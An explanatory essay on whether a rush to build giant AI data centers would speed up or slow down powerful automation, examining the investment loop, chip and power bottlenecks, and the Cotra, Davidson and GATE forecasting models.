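# Would the rush to build giant AI training systems speed up or slow down powerful automation?

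## The argument and the terms it needs

Companies make artificial intelligence (AI) models by running enormous calculations on specialized chips. The computing power they have available is called "compute", and it can be measured in arithmetic operations, chips or the electricity the chips use. The compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a running set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. To sustain that growth, technology companies are building data centers, which house the chips and the equipment to power and cool them. A single site can cost more than $30 billion.

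An argument that took shape between 2020 and 2023 holds that the success of this buildout could lead to still more building. If it does, powerful automation, meaning AI that can do a large share of the work people are now paid to do, could come much sooner than it would with steady spending. The argument is open to doubt because chip factories, power plants and buildings take years to add. A company that wants ten times as much of everything by next year may mostly end up spending more without getting much more.

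In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI automates some valuable work, such as writing software or answering customers.
2. That success raises the return that companies and investors expect from better AI.
3. They put more money into larger training systems.
4. The larger systems yield more capable models, which automate more work, and the process goes back to step 2.

This cycle is the investment loop. Numbers help here, even invented ones. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview from June 2023, the host Dwarkesh Patel supposed that a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $500 million. The developer recovers the cost, has $400 million for the next model, and that one brings in $4 billion. Everything hangs on the ratio between one round and the next. Had the $400 million model earned only $420 million, the developer would have had $20 million left over, and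 the loop would have needed outside money to go round again. (The example also leaves out the cost of running the model for customers, which is large.)

The loop requires only that AI earn enough to cover its costs while it is still quite limited, not that it can do everything a person can. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, thought it likely that models trained only on short tasks, where success or failure is clear within seconds or minutes, could fully automate more than 5% of economically valuable human labor or make it far more efficient. Her examples included customer service calls and routine coding.

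### Training, inference and effective compute

Training is the one-off computation that produces a model. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, measures training compute as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the entire run, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. This total is the same whether the finished model serves ten people or a billion. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a job, and total inference compute rises with every use.

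Training largely determines what a model can do, while inference, or running the model, determines how much work it does. A developer whose model has learned bookkeeping still needs chips to run it on every set of books. Both use the same stock of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. In 2024, most of the research and training share went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. So "giant training system" is a loose name for a facility that handles experiments, final training runs and inference. The distinction between training and inference has blurred further since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer, because such models can use extra inference to produce better answers.

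The main evidence that a larger training run gives a better model is that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute, training data and model size grow together. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. They are regular enough that a developer can estimate the gain from a bigger run before deciding whether to fund it.

Customers don't buy low prediction error, though. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. With the developer and release period held fixed, ten times the training compute was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to roughly 69%. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences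 in performance. An exam score is a weak measure of how well a model can do a job, and this is a correlation across models rather than an experiment. Still, we would expect this pattern if step 4 of the argument held.

Better algorithms help too, and "effective compute" puts them on the same scale as chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a convenient form for this:

C = k log F + b

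Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain from scale, b is the quality of the training recipe, and log is the natural logarithm. If researchers improve the recipe so that b rises by Δb, capability rises as much as if F had been multiplied by e^(Δb/k). Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by that factor. Mertens and colleagues estimate that algorithmic advances shared across the field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period they studied. A developer who also used ten times as much actual compute would have had 75 times the effective compute.

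The multiplication oversimplifies a little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run, so the same invention helps a large model much more than a small one. Two such changes may account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, a shortage of chips also holds back some of the progress usually attributed to software.

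### What a giant system consists of, and who builds it

The basic unit is the AI chip, a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs about half of those sold, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips beside the processor, supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. It is the most expensive component, and three companies make most of it. Production "scales only as fast as the slowest link," according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

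Chips then go into racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 of them in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the equipment. A fast network connects the racks because the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results. The system also needs buildings, an outdoor cooling plant, backup generators and a power supply.

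OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas illustrates the scale of giant AI data centers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that it needs $32 billion in construction and computing equipment, a few thousand construction workers, around two years, and as much electricity as Seattle. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The usual unit for comparing sites is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip from 2022. The largest known data center has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

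No single company decides to build a giant training system. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those three and Meta are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers, and they pay for a large part of the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment). Google and Meta also develop frontier models on their own hardware. The chipmaker TSMC and the memory makers decide how many factories to build based on their own forecasts of demand. Those forecasts have often been too low, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. An AI company's eagerness to build therefore leads to new chip factories only after several other firms are convinced of the demand.

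### Speeding up or slowing down

Suppose automation succeeds and everyone wants to build at once. Does effective compute then grow faster than it would have anyway, and if so, by how much and how soon? The loop reinforces automation to the extent that this demand increases supply, but where inputs cannot expand quickly, the extra spending leads to higher prices and longer waits.

"Slow down" can mean two things here, and they need different evidence. A rush might add little to what steady investment would have achieved. Or it might delay automation compared with having no rush, which is much harder to establish. For instance, a rush could make chips too expensive for researchers who would have found better algorithms, or hasty building could turn local residents against data centers they would have accepted at a slower pace.

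The bottleneck is whichever input limits the pace at a given time. It can raise costs, add delay or set a ceiling.

Some bottlenecks raise the cost of the loop without stopping it, and the high price gives suppliers a reason to expand. On New Year's Eve, for example, taxis are still available, but at three times the usual fare, which draws more drivers onto the road. AI companies have also faced higher prices. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that by the spring of 2026 the rent for an H100, by then a four-year-old design, had risen by around 30% since November because customers could not get newer chips.

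Delay is different because spending more may do little to shorten it. A house builder, for example, has to let the concrete foundation harden before putting up the walls. For AI, the equivalent is lead time, the time between deciding to build something and first using it. If a new site takes two years, companies can't use the compute they buy with revenue from this year's models until two years from now, unless they take the risk of building before the revenue arrives. Lead times can be shortened, however. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years.

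A ceiling is a limit that neither money nor waiting can overcome, such as a theater's 800 seats when 900 people want to see tonight's performance. One ceiling in AI is the length of training runs. Developers have been lengthening them by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but a run of more than about nine months stops making economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Another ceiling is leading developers' share of the world's chips, which cannot exceed 100%. Training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year, while the compute in the chips sold each quarter has lately grown only 2.5-fold a year. Leading developers can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share, but Epoch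 AI points out that well before they reached 100%, their growth would depend much more directly on how fast the whole industry produces compute.

The same input can act as a ceiling, a delay or a higher price, depending on how far ahead one looks. By early 2026 the three big memory makers had sold most of that year's supply. A buyer who wanted memory that summer faced something close to a ceiling, while one planning for 2029 faced a delay, and both faced a higher price. Much of the disagreement about the investment loop arises because people have different time spans in mind.

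### Where the argument comes from

In a 2020 report, Cotra forecast when someone could train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much training compute such a system would need, using the human brain and other biological quantities as reference points, and then when that much compute would become affordable. For systems built like existing neural networks, the median requirement ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending mainly on the length of the tasks the system had to learn from. When this became affordable depended on better algorithms, cheaper chips and willingness to spend on the largest training run. Cotra therefore had to forecast spending too, and projected that it would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double roughly every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

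Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra's forecasts were close on spending and chip prices but far off on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the predicted 30%. The spending curve was fixed in advance, so a run of commercial successes would not have raised it. That matters more for the investment loop than the forecast's accuracy.

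Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) presents lessons from a model in which spending accelerates as AI takes over more tasks. Epoch AI later built a similar feedback into GATE, a model of the whole economy. Davidson also listed reasons why extra money might not buy progress quickly. New researchers can take years to become useful, doubling their number less than doubles the work done, and the supply chain for chips is so complex that output is hard to raise.

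Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, which Davidson did this work for, extended the argument to industry in the 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expected training runs to reach $100 billion largely by turning existing chip factories over to AI, at a time when Nvidia made up less than a tenth of TSMC's revenue. A trillion-dollar run would need new factories. If AI revenue were high enough and factories were the bottleneck, Shulman said, their price "could skyrocket", and companies might go to unprecedented lengths to build them faster. He described a later stage in which robots build more robots and the stock of machines doubles in less than a year.

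Shulman also described how progress could slow. Chips, money and scientists can be moved into AI from elsewhere only once. If that shift ended before AI could do much of the skilled work, progress would fall back to the pace of general economic growth. By May 2026, CNAS judged that chip production had become a limit on the buildout. Shulman expected that, in this situation, high prices would lead companies to build new factories.

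## Why successful automation would attract money into compute

Manufacturers will respond to high chip prices by building new factories only if they expect buyers to keep paying those prices. That depends on whether early success at automation persuades companies and investors to put more money into compute. They have reason to do so because the world spends a great deal on wages, a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes, and a company that builds late may lose its customers to one that built early.

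### The value of 1% of the world's work

The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, found that workers' share of world income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004. This cost workers $2.4 trillion in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*. If 1.6% of world income is $2.4 trillion, the whole is $150 trillion. Workers receive roughly half of that, or $75 trillion, so the pay for 1% of the world's work is about $750 billion a year. Customers would save that much if AI did the work for free, so that is a rough upper limit on what they would pay for it.

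How much compute could $750 billion a year support? Suppose that chips lose 30% of their value every year, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, and that investors want a return of 10%. Each dollar invested in chips then has to bring in 40 cents a year:

K = V / (d + r)

Here K is the total value of the chips, V is the yearly income available to pay for them, d is the fraction of the chips' value lost each year, and r is the yearly rate of return to investors. With V at $750 billion, K is about $1.9 trillion. Around $560 billion a year would go toward replacing chips and $190 billion to investors.

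But a developer might capture far less than the full value. If competition lets it charge only a tenth of the wages it replaces, it would earn $75 billion a year, which would support about $190 billion of chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though some of that was unrelated to AI (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

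The answer also depends on how long chips stay useful. Google's servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, a loss of about 17% a year. At that rate the two stocks rise to $2.8 trillion and $280 billion. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out electricity, buildings and staff. The ILO's figure also seems to adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, since world output at market exchange rates was nearer $110 trillion, and AI companies pay for chips at market rates. (Epoch AI's GATE model goes further and works out the best path of investment over time.)

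Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a paper's projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year. If everything it paid for lost 30% of its value a year, that spending would maintain about $4.3 trillion of assets, which would have to earn $1.7 trillion a year. AI could earn that by doing work that accounts for a little over 2% of the world's pay if sellers collected its full value, or 23% if they collected only a tenth. The true requirement is lower because buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips. The share of the value that sellers can keep clearly matters as much as how much work AI can do.

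All these sums are in dollars. If a rush to build doubles the price of chips, $1.9 trillion buys half as many of them.

### One training run, many copies

An accounting firm that needs a thousand more bookkeepers has to find and train a thousand people, while an AI developer can train one model and run as many copies as its chips allow. If training costs $1 billion, it adds $1 to the cost of each job when the model does a billion jobs, and one cent when it does 100 billion.

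Epoch AI argues that copying also leads to increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the input gives more than twice the output. The argument rests on two assumptions. One is that doubling inference compute doubles output, because twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work. The other is that a developer can trade training compute for inference compute. It can, for example, train a small model for longer than usual, so that each answer takes less computing. Or it can save on training and let the model make several attempts at a problem, then pick the best. From these assumptions it follows that

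output ∝ I × T^c

where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c describes the terms of the trade. When c is 1, a model with ten times the training needs a tenth of the inference to do the same work. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

A developer that uses 10^26 FLOP for training and the same amount for inference could double its output by doubling inference alone. It could also do so by doubling training alone, because the better model needs only half as much inference per job. Doubling both would quadruple output for twice the compute. A developer whose product is selling therefore has a reason to buy chips to train a better model as well as to run more copies of the old one, and a big developer can get more work out of each chip than a small one.

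More training can make up for less inference, or the other way round, but typically only over a few factors of ten. Epoch AI points out that increasing returns don't need an unlimited tradeoff, only one that holds while training and inference stay roughly in proportion. Even then, the gains for any particular task run out, because beyond some point further training does not noticeably improve performance, as with a bookkeeping model that already makes almost no mistakes.

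Epoch AI also sets aside the effect on prices, which is a serious omission in an argument about incentives. If quadrupling the supply of automated bookkeeping cuts its price by three quarters, revenue stays the same while the developer pays for twice as much compute.

### The cost of building late

Competition can make it worthwhile for a company to buy chips now, even if they will be cheaper later. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, a company that delays a $10 billion purchase by a year can get the same computing power for about $7 billion. But if a rival would use that year to win customers worth $4 billion in profit, the company would lose more by waiting than the $3 billion it saved.

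Amazon defended its spending in similar terms in October 2026. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported that the company plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. On a call with investors, chief executive Andy Jassy agreed that it might be easier to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in." 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the call, also reports Jassy as saying that Amazon has to invest to keep its lead. Jassy had a strong reason to make the spending sound unavoidable, since it worried investors and the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading. Still, Amazon is backing the statement with its own money and expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

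Anthropic has a similar worry, more closely tied to the investment loop. Its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, describes a plan to use AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

How much a company loses by being late depends on whether the leader takes the whole market. Jassy doesn't expect that to happen with models. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), he thinks six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, and that most customers will use several. A developer that falls a year behind might then still find buyers, at lower prices. Amazon's cloud business can rent chips to whichever developers do well, so having capacity ready matters more to it than guessing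 the winner.

Rivalry makes each company build sooner without adding any customers. If five companies each build enough for 30% of the market, together they have built enough for 150% of it. Some of the money invested may therefore earn a poor return, which would make the next round of building harder to fund.

### Signs of demand

Anthropic's revenue is the clearest sign that customers will pay for AI. It rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and the dollar increase shrank from nearly $7 billion to $5.4 billion. But at 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

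Some of the slowdown may reflect customers moving to other developers rather than losing interest in AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's for a while, and he also mentions claims that use dips in the summer. Demand for the hardware that runs AI held up better. Sales at Amazon's cloud business rose 39.3% from a year earlier to $46 billion, the fastest growth in nearly five years. Jassy said the business was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that "customers are gobbling it up."

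The big four also raised their planned spending for 2026, from a little over $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion that month, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to other companies delivering capacity late.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) tries to compare demand with what AI chips can process, measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. To estimate supply, the researchers imagined one capable model, the openly available Kimi K2.6, running on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

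They first calculated how long a rack of chips would take to read a batch of requests and write the replies. The chips have to do arithmetic and move data in and out of memory, and whichever takes longer determines the total time. They then adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs of a very similar model, which lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

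Total output depends heavily on the length of each request. All the racks together could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million with 128,000-token requests, which are more typical of an AI agent working through a large software project. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is harder to estimate. The researchers calculated how many tokens software engineers would use if all those who already used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's employees averaged roughly a million output tokens a day each, while some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, enough for 5 million tokens from an expensive model or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of them use AI daily, so the total would be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Token use at Google and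 across the industry had been growing about tenfold a year.

On these numbers, the chips had ample capacity for short requests but could have far too little for long ones. The growth rates are more worrying for anyone who needs chips. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold each year, so even a hundredfold surplus would be gone in a little over four years.

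That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Much of the tenfold growth could have come from small models, which need far less computing per token, and more efficient models may keep reducing the computing each job needs. The supply estimate is too low in leaving out 60% of the world's computing power, but it also assumes that the chips it counts spend all their time on inference, when developers use a large part of theirs for research. The demand estimate is based on what engineers might want at the prices of the time, but a shortage would raise those prices.

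AI companies were already rationing compute. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic made allowances run down faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged.

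Rationing alone doesn't prove that more chips would pay for themselves. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, told the magazine that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so a $20 subscription can buy more than $20 worth of computing. Many people will want more of something sold below cost. Heim thought companies preferred limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep using the product. He also warned that a company that builds too much ends up with huge sums tied up in idle equipment.

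Prices are stronger evidence, because buyers are actually paying them. H100 rents were rising that spring, when a chip that old would normally get cheaper. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought about $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter. The company says that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute on multi-year contracts, and names it as the main cause of that quarter's operating loss. Customers' money was clearly reaching the chip market, where part of it went to higher prices caused by scarcity.

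### Could the money dry up?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative but think that people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to test for safety. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find that adoption across the economy is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

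Slow adoption is especially bad for investors in chips because chips lose value much faster than assets like railroad track. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips and the customers arrive two years late. If the chips lose 30% of their value each year, they will be worth $49 billion by then.

The best reply is that the loop can go far before most of the economy adopts AI. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when most firms were barely using AI, and 1% of the world's labor income is a very large market for a company with $17 billion in quarterly sales. Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and want institutions to change so that people can benefit from them. Their argument seems strongest against the later rounds of the loop. Software companies can adopt a coding agent within weeks, but each further round needs a bigger market than the last,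 which eventually has to include hospitals, courts and government offices.

Competition could also leave AI developers with little profit, even if AI does a great deal of valuable work. Anthropic said price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. In Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, a less capable model.

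Low prices can also increase demand for compute, because people find more uses for something cheap. A price that just covers the cost of inference pays for the chips that run the model, including a normal return to their owner, but not for the training run. Competition therefore threatens funding for large training runs more than funding for inference, unless a developer can stay far enough ahead to charge extra or has another business to pay for training. So far, the price cuts have been modest compared with the growth in use. Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter when it gave up that $600 million.

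The third doubt is whether AI has made the economy more productive at all. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large." Furman (2026), *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP, yet has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. The 0.3% figure leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Carollo and colleagues also find small effects on productivity so far, and think the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly has earlier causes.

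This is weaker evidence against the loop than it may seem. Anthropic's third-quarter sales annualize to $68 billion, about 0.2% of US GDP even if every customer were American. Even if customers were getting twice the value they paid for, the gain would be hard to find in national statistics. More troubling, many customers may be paying to find out whether AI is useful and will stop if it isn't. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports that Furman said in July that some firms had become less productive for now because they had hired people to work out how to use AI. He said most firms had not adopted it on a large scale and perhaps 10% were seeing substantial gains, but he was optimistic that the others would follow, even if the models stopped improving.

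Furman's central forecast was that US productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. In an economy of about $34 trillion, the extra percentage point is worth some $340 billion in the first year and around $1 trillion a year by the third. On the earlier assumptions, AI companies' revenue would support about $1.3 trillion of chips if they collected half of that $1 trillion, and about $250 billion if they collected a tenth. The lower figure is less than a third of what the United States now spends on data centers and their equipment a year.

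## Models of the loop between automation and investment

Whether success at automation leads to faster and faster building depends on how strongly spending responds to better AI, and on how much compute the extra money buys. A toy model with made-up numbers shows how the two combine. Let C be the stock of compute at the start of a year, S the spending on compute during the year, and N the compute that this spending buys. All three equal 1 in the first year. After that, spending rises with the stock, because more compute means more capable AI and more customers, and purchases rise with spending:

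S = C^a

N = S^b = C^(ab)

If chipmakers can expand easily, b is close to 1 and twice the money buys about twice the compute. When supply is tight, b is lower and part of the money goes to higher prices. The stock's yearly growth rate is N/C, which equals C^(ab − 1). As the stock gets larger, this rate rises if ab is more than 1, stays the same if ab is 1, and falls if ab is less than 1.

The table keeps a at 1.5, so that doubling the stock raises spending 2.8-fold, and varies only the supply of chips.

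| b | a × b | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 3 | Growth in year 5 | Stock after 5 years | Price in year 5 (year 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 100% | 134% | 192% | 76 | 2.7 |
| 0.67 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 32 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 43% | 12 | 6.8 |

With the tightest supply, companies spend 25 times as much in year 5 as in year 1 and get 3.6 times as much compute. They still end up with a stock of 12, twice the 6 they would have had with flat spending. A rush below the threshold still speeds up AI, but each round adds less than the one before. A rush would slow AI down in this model only if b were negative, so that more spending led to fewer chips.

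Even a loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself can greatly magnify progress that would have happened anyway. Suppose chip designs improve so that the same purchase yields 30% more compute every year. With flat spending, the stock of compute would eventually grow 30% a year. With a × b at 0.6, its growth would settle at 93% a year, because 1.3^(1/(1 − 0.6)) is 1.93.

Both exponents can vary. With increasing returns and steady prices, a could be as high as 2, but if prices fall as fast as output rises, a is zero. The exponent b may be very low over six months and close to 1 over ten years.

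### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model replaces these exponents with detailed guesses about research, spending and chip production. Its main result is the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The model weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably put the AI to work within a year if they made it a priority, and that enough chips exist to replace everyone who does the task.

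The calculation is roughly a distance divided by a speed. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures the distance in effective compute, and estimates that training AI for all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much as training AI for 20% of them. There is little evidence for this figure. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or a factor of 90,000. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggested a factor of only about 100. Davidson thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million was plausible.

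The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × compute per dollar × dollars spent

In the model, investors and governments "wake up" to what AI could be worth once it can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* equates with about $3 trillion of economic value a year. Annual growth in research spending then rises from 4% to 17% for hardware and from 20% to 25% for software. The largest training run's share of the world's AI compute triples every year, while total spending on compute doubles about every three years.

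The tripling ends when the largest training run nears the limit on its share of the world's chips. Davidson expected that, as of 2030, this share could grow by a factor of 10 to 100. The model also caps spending on the largest run at about 1% of world output, though most simulations reach full automation before spending hits that cap.

In a simplified version with these limits and no help from AI in research, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year while the share is rising and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. If the rising share provides the first 10-fold increase, the remaining 1,000-fold increase takes seven or eight years at the slower rate. The full simulation has more bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. When Davidson lets AI contribute to research and economic growth, takeoff shortens to about five years.

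That last step matters a great deal. Suppose AI takes over a fraction x of the tasks in a research laboratory. The staff can then concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). If the laboratory can run a huge number of AI workers on the automated tasks, output rises further, but the tasks left to humans increasingly limit it. Davidson's best guess for the upper limit is 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating 20% of the tasks would raise output by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95, and automating half by a factor of 2 to 8.

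Davidson also ran the model many times with randomly chosen assumptions. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. Takeoffs of less than a year came mostly from runs with a small gap, which developers could cross by moving existing chips into one very large training run, without waiting for anything to be built.

How much of the speed comes from the rush to build? Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a breakdown. Converted from powers of ten into yearly multiples, it looks like this:

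| Source of growth in effective compute | Previous decade | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 3.2× a year | 2× a year |
| Cheaper compute | 1.3× a year | 1.6× a year |
| Better algorithms | 2.5× a year | 6.3× a year |
| Total | 10× a year | 20× a year |

Spending contributes less during takeoff than before it, because developers run into limits on budgets and chips. Growth still doubles because AI speeds up research, especially on algorithms. The short takeoffs therefore support the idea that AI can accelerate AI research much better than the idea that a surge in spending can.

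The model doesn't test how well chip supply responds to money, either. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* argues that after the wake-up, the difficulty of designing and making chips, rather than willingness to pay, will limit compute. It sets the growth of global spending on compute at 22% a year, by analogy with past growth in the chip industry's revenue (6–18% a year), TSMC's revenue (14–29%) and wartime munitions production (20–45%). Doubling the number of chip factories in the time it takes to build one would give 14–35%. Davidson calls the estimates in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

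The report also treats dollars as a stand-in for the number of chips and ignores any rise in chip prices. In the toy model's terms, Davidson leaves out b and guesses the growth of N directly.

That guess looks low for the years since. Spending growth of 22% and chips whose performance per dollar doubles every three years would raise the compute sold by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The actual factor has recently been 2.5, and investors did not wait for AI to earn anything close to $3 trillion a year. But during this period the industry could still switch existing factories to making AI chips, the one-off shift that Shulman described. Davidson's 22% may prove more accurate once there is little capacity left to switch.

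### Critiques of the takeoff model

Critics have objected to the structure of Davidson's model as well as to its numbers. One problem is in the computer code, which derives the compute needed for 5% automation from the compute needed for full automation (T) and the gap between 20% and 100% (G):

compute for 5% automation = T / G^(9.5/7)

Davidson's best guesses are 10^36 FLOP for T and 10^4 for G, which give about 10^30.6 FLOP for 5% automation. If somebody learned that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as Davidson thought, but learned nothing new about the easier ones, T would become 10^39 and G would become 10^7. 20% automation would still take 10^32 FLOP, but the formula would give 10^29.5 FLOP for 5% automation, about a twelfth of the earlier figure. The investment rush would then start some two and a half years sooner, only because of the shape of a curve that Davidson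 chose partly for convenience. A different curve removes the effect, so the flaw can be fixed, but it shows how much the date of the rush depends on a detail that few users of the model would notice.

A broader objection is that the model lets users change one assumption at a time, when in reality several would change together. Davidson concluded that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means that full automation arrives earlier, because weaker AI systems have longer to speed up research. This holds in the model, but an actual takeoff might be slow because companies find it hard to fit AI into their work. The same difficulty could reduce how much AI helps in the laboratory, in which case full automation would come later.

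The calculation is also sensitive to how much researchers get in one another's way. Under Davidson's best guesses, a much harsher penalty for this delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. It isn't clear that the harsher penalty is right for AI, because an assistant that writes all of a scientist's code may let the same scientist work twice as fast, with no extra people to coordinate.

Other objections concern what the model leaves out. Training data could run short or get worse, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the most advanced chips. Automation can also create new jobs that AI can't yet do, adding to the tasks it must master before it can perform all cognitive work. Davidson acknowledged that the model ignores delays in deploying AI, and used rough judgment to adjust his estimates for such gaps. The adjusted estimates keep the median takeoff at three years but give a 20% chance that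 it lasts more than ten.

Some errors make the forecasts too slow rather than too fast. Davidson adopted Cotra's assumption about algorithms, which proved much too cautious. According to Davidson's summary, a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation two to five years closer and shorten takeoff.

### GATE and its all-knowing planner

Davidson had to guess how investors would react to automation. The paper *GATE* (2025) presents a model that calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means that investment is an output of the model rather than an input.

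The model has three modules. The AI development module turns spending on hardware and research into effective compute. The automation module calculates which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" the available chips can run. The macroeconomic module combines these digital workers with people and ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, to produce the world's output. Some of that output goes back into AI development.

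The rule for automation is simple:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

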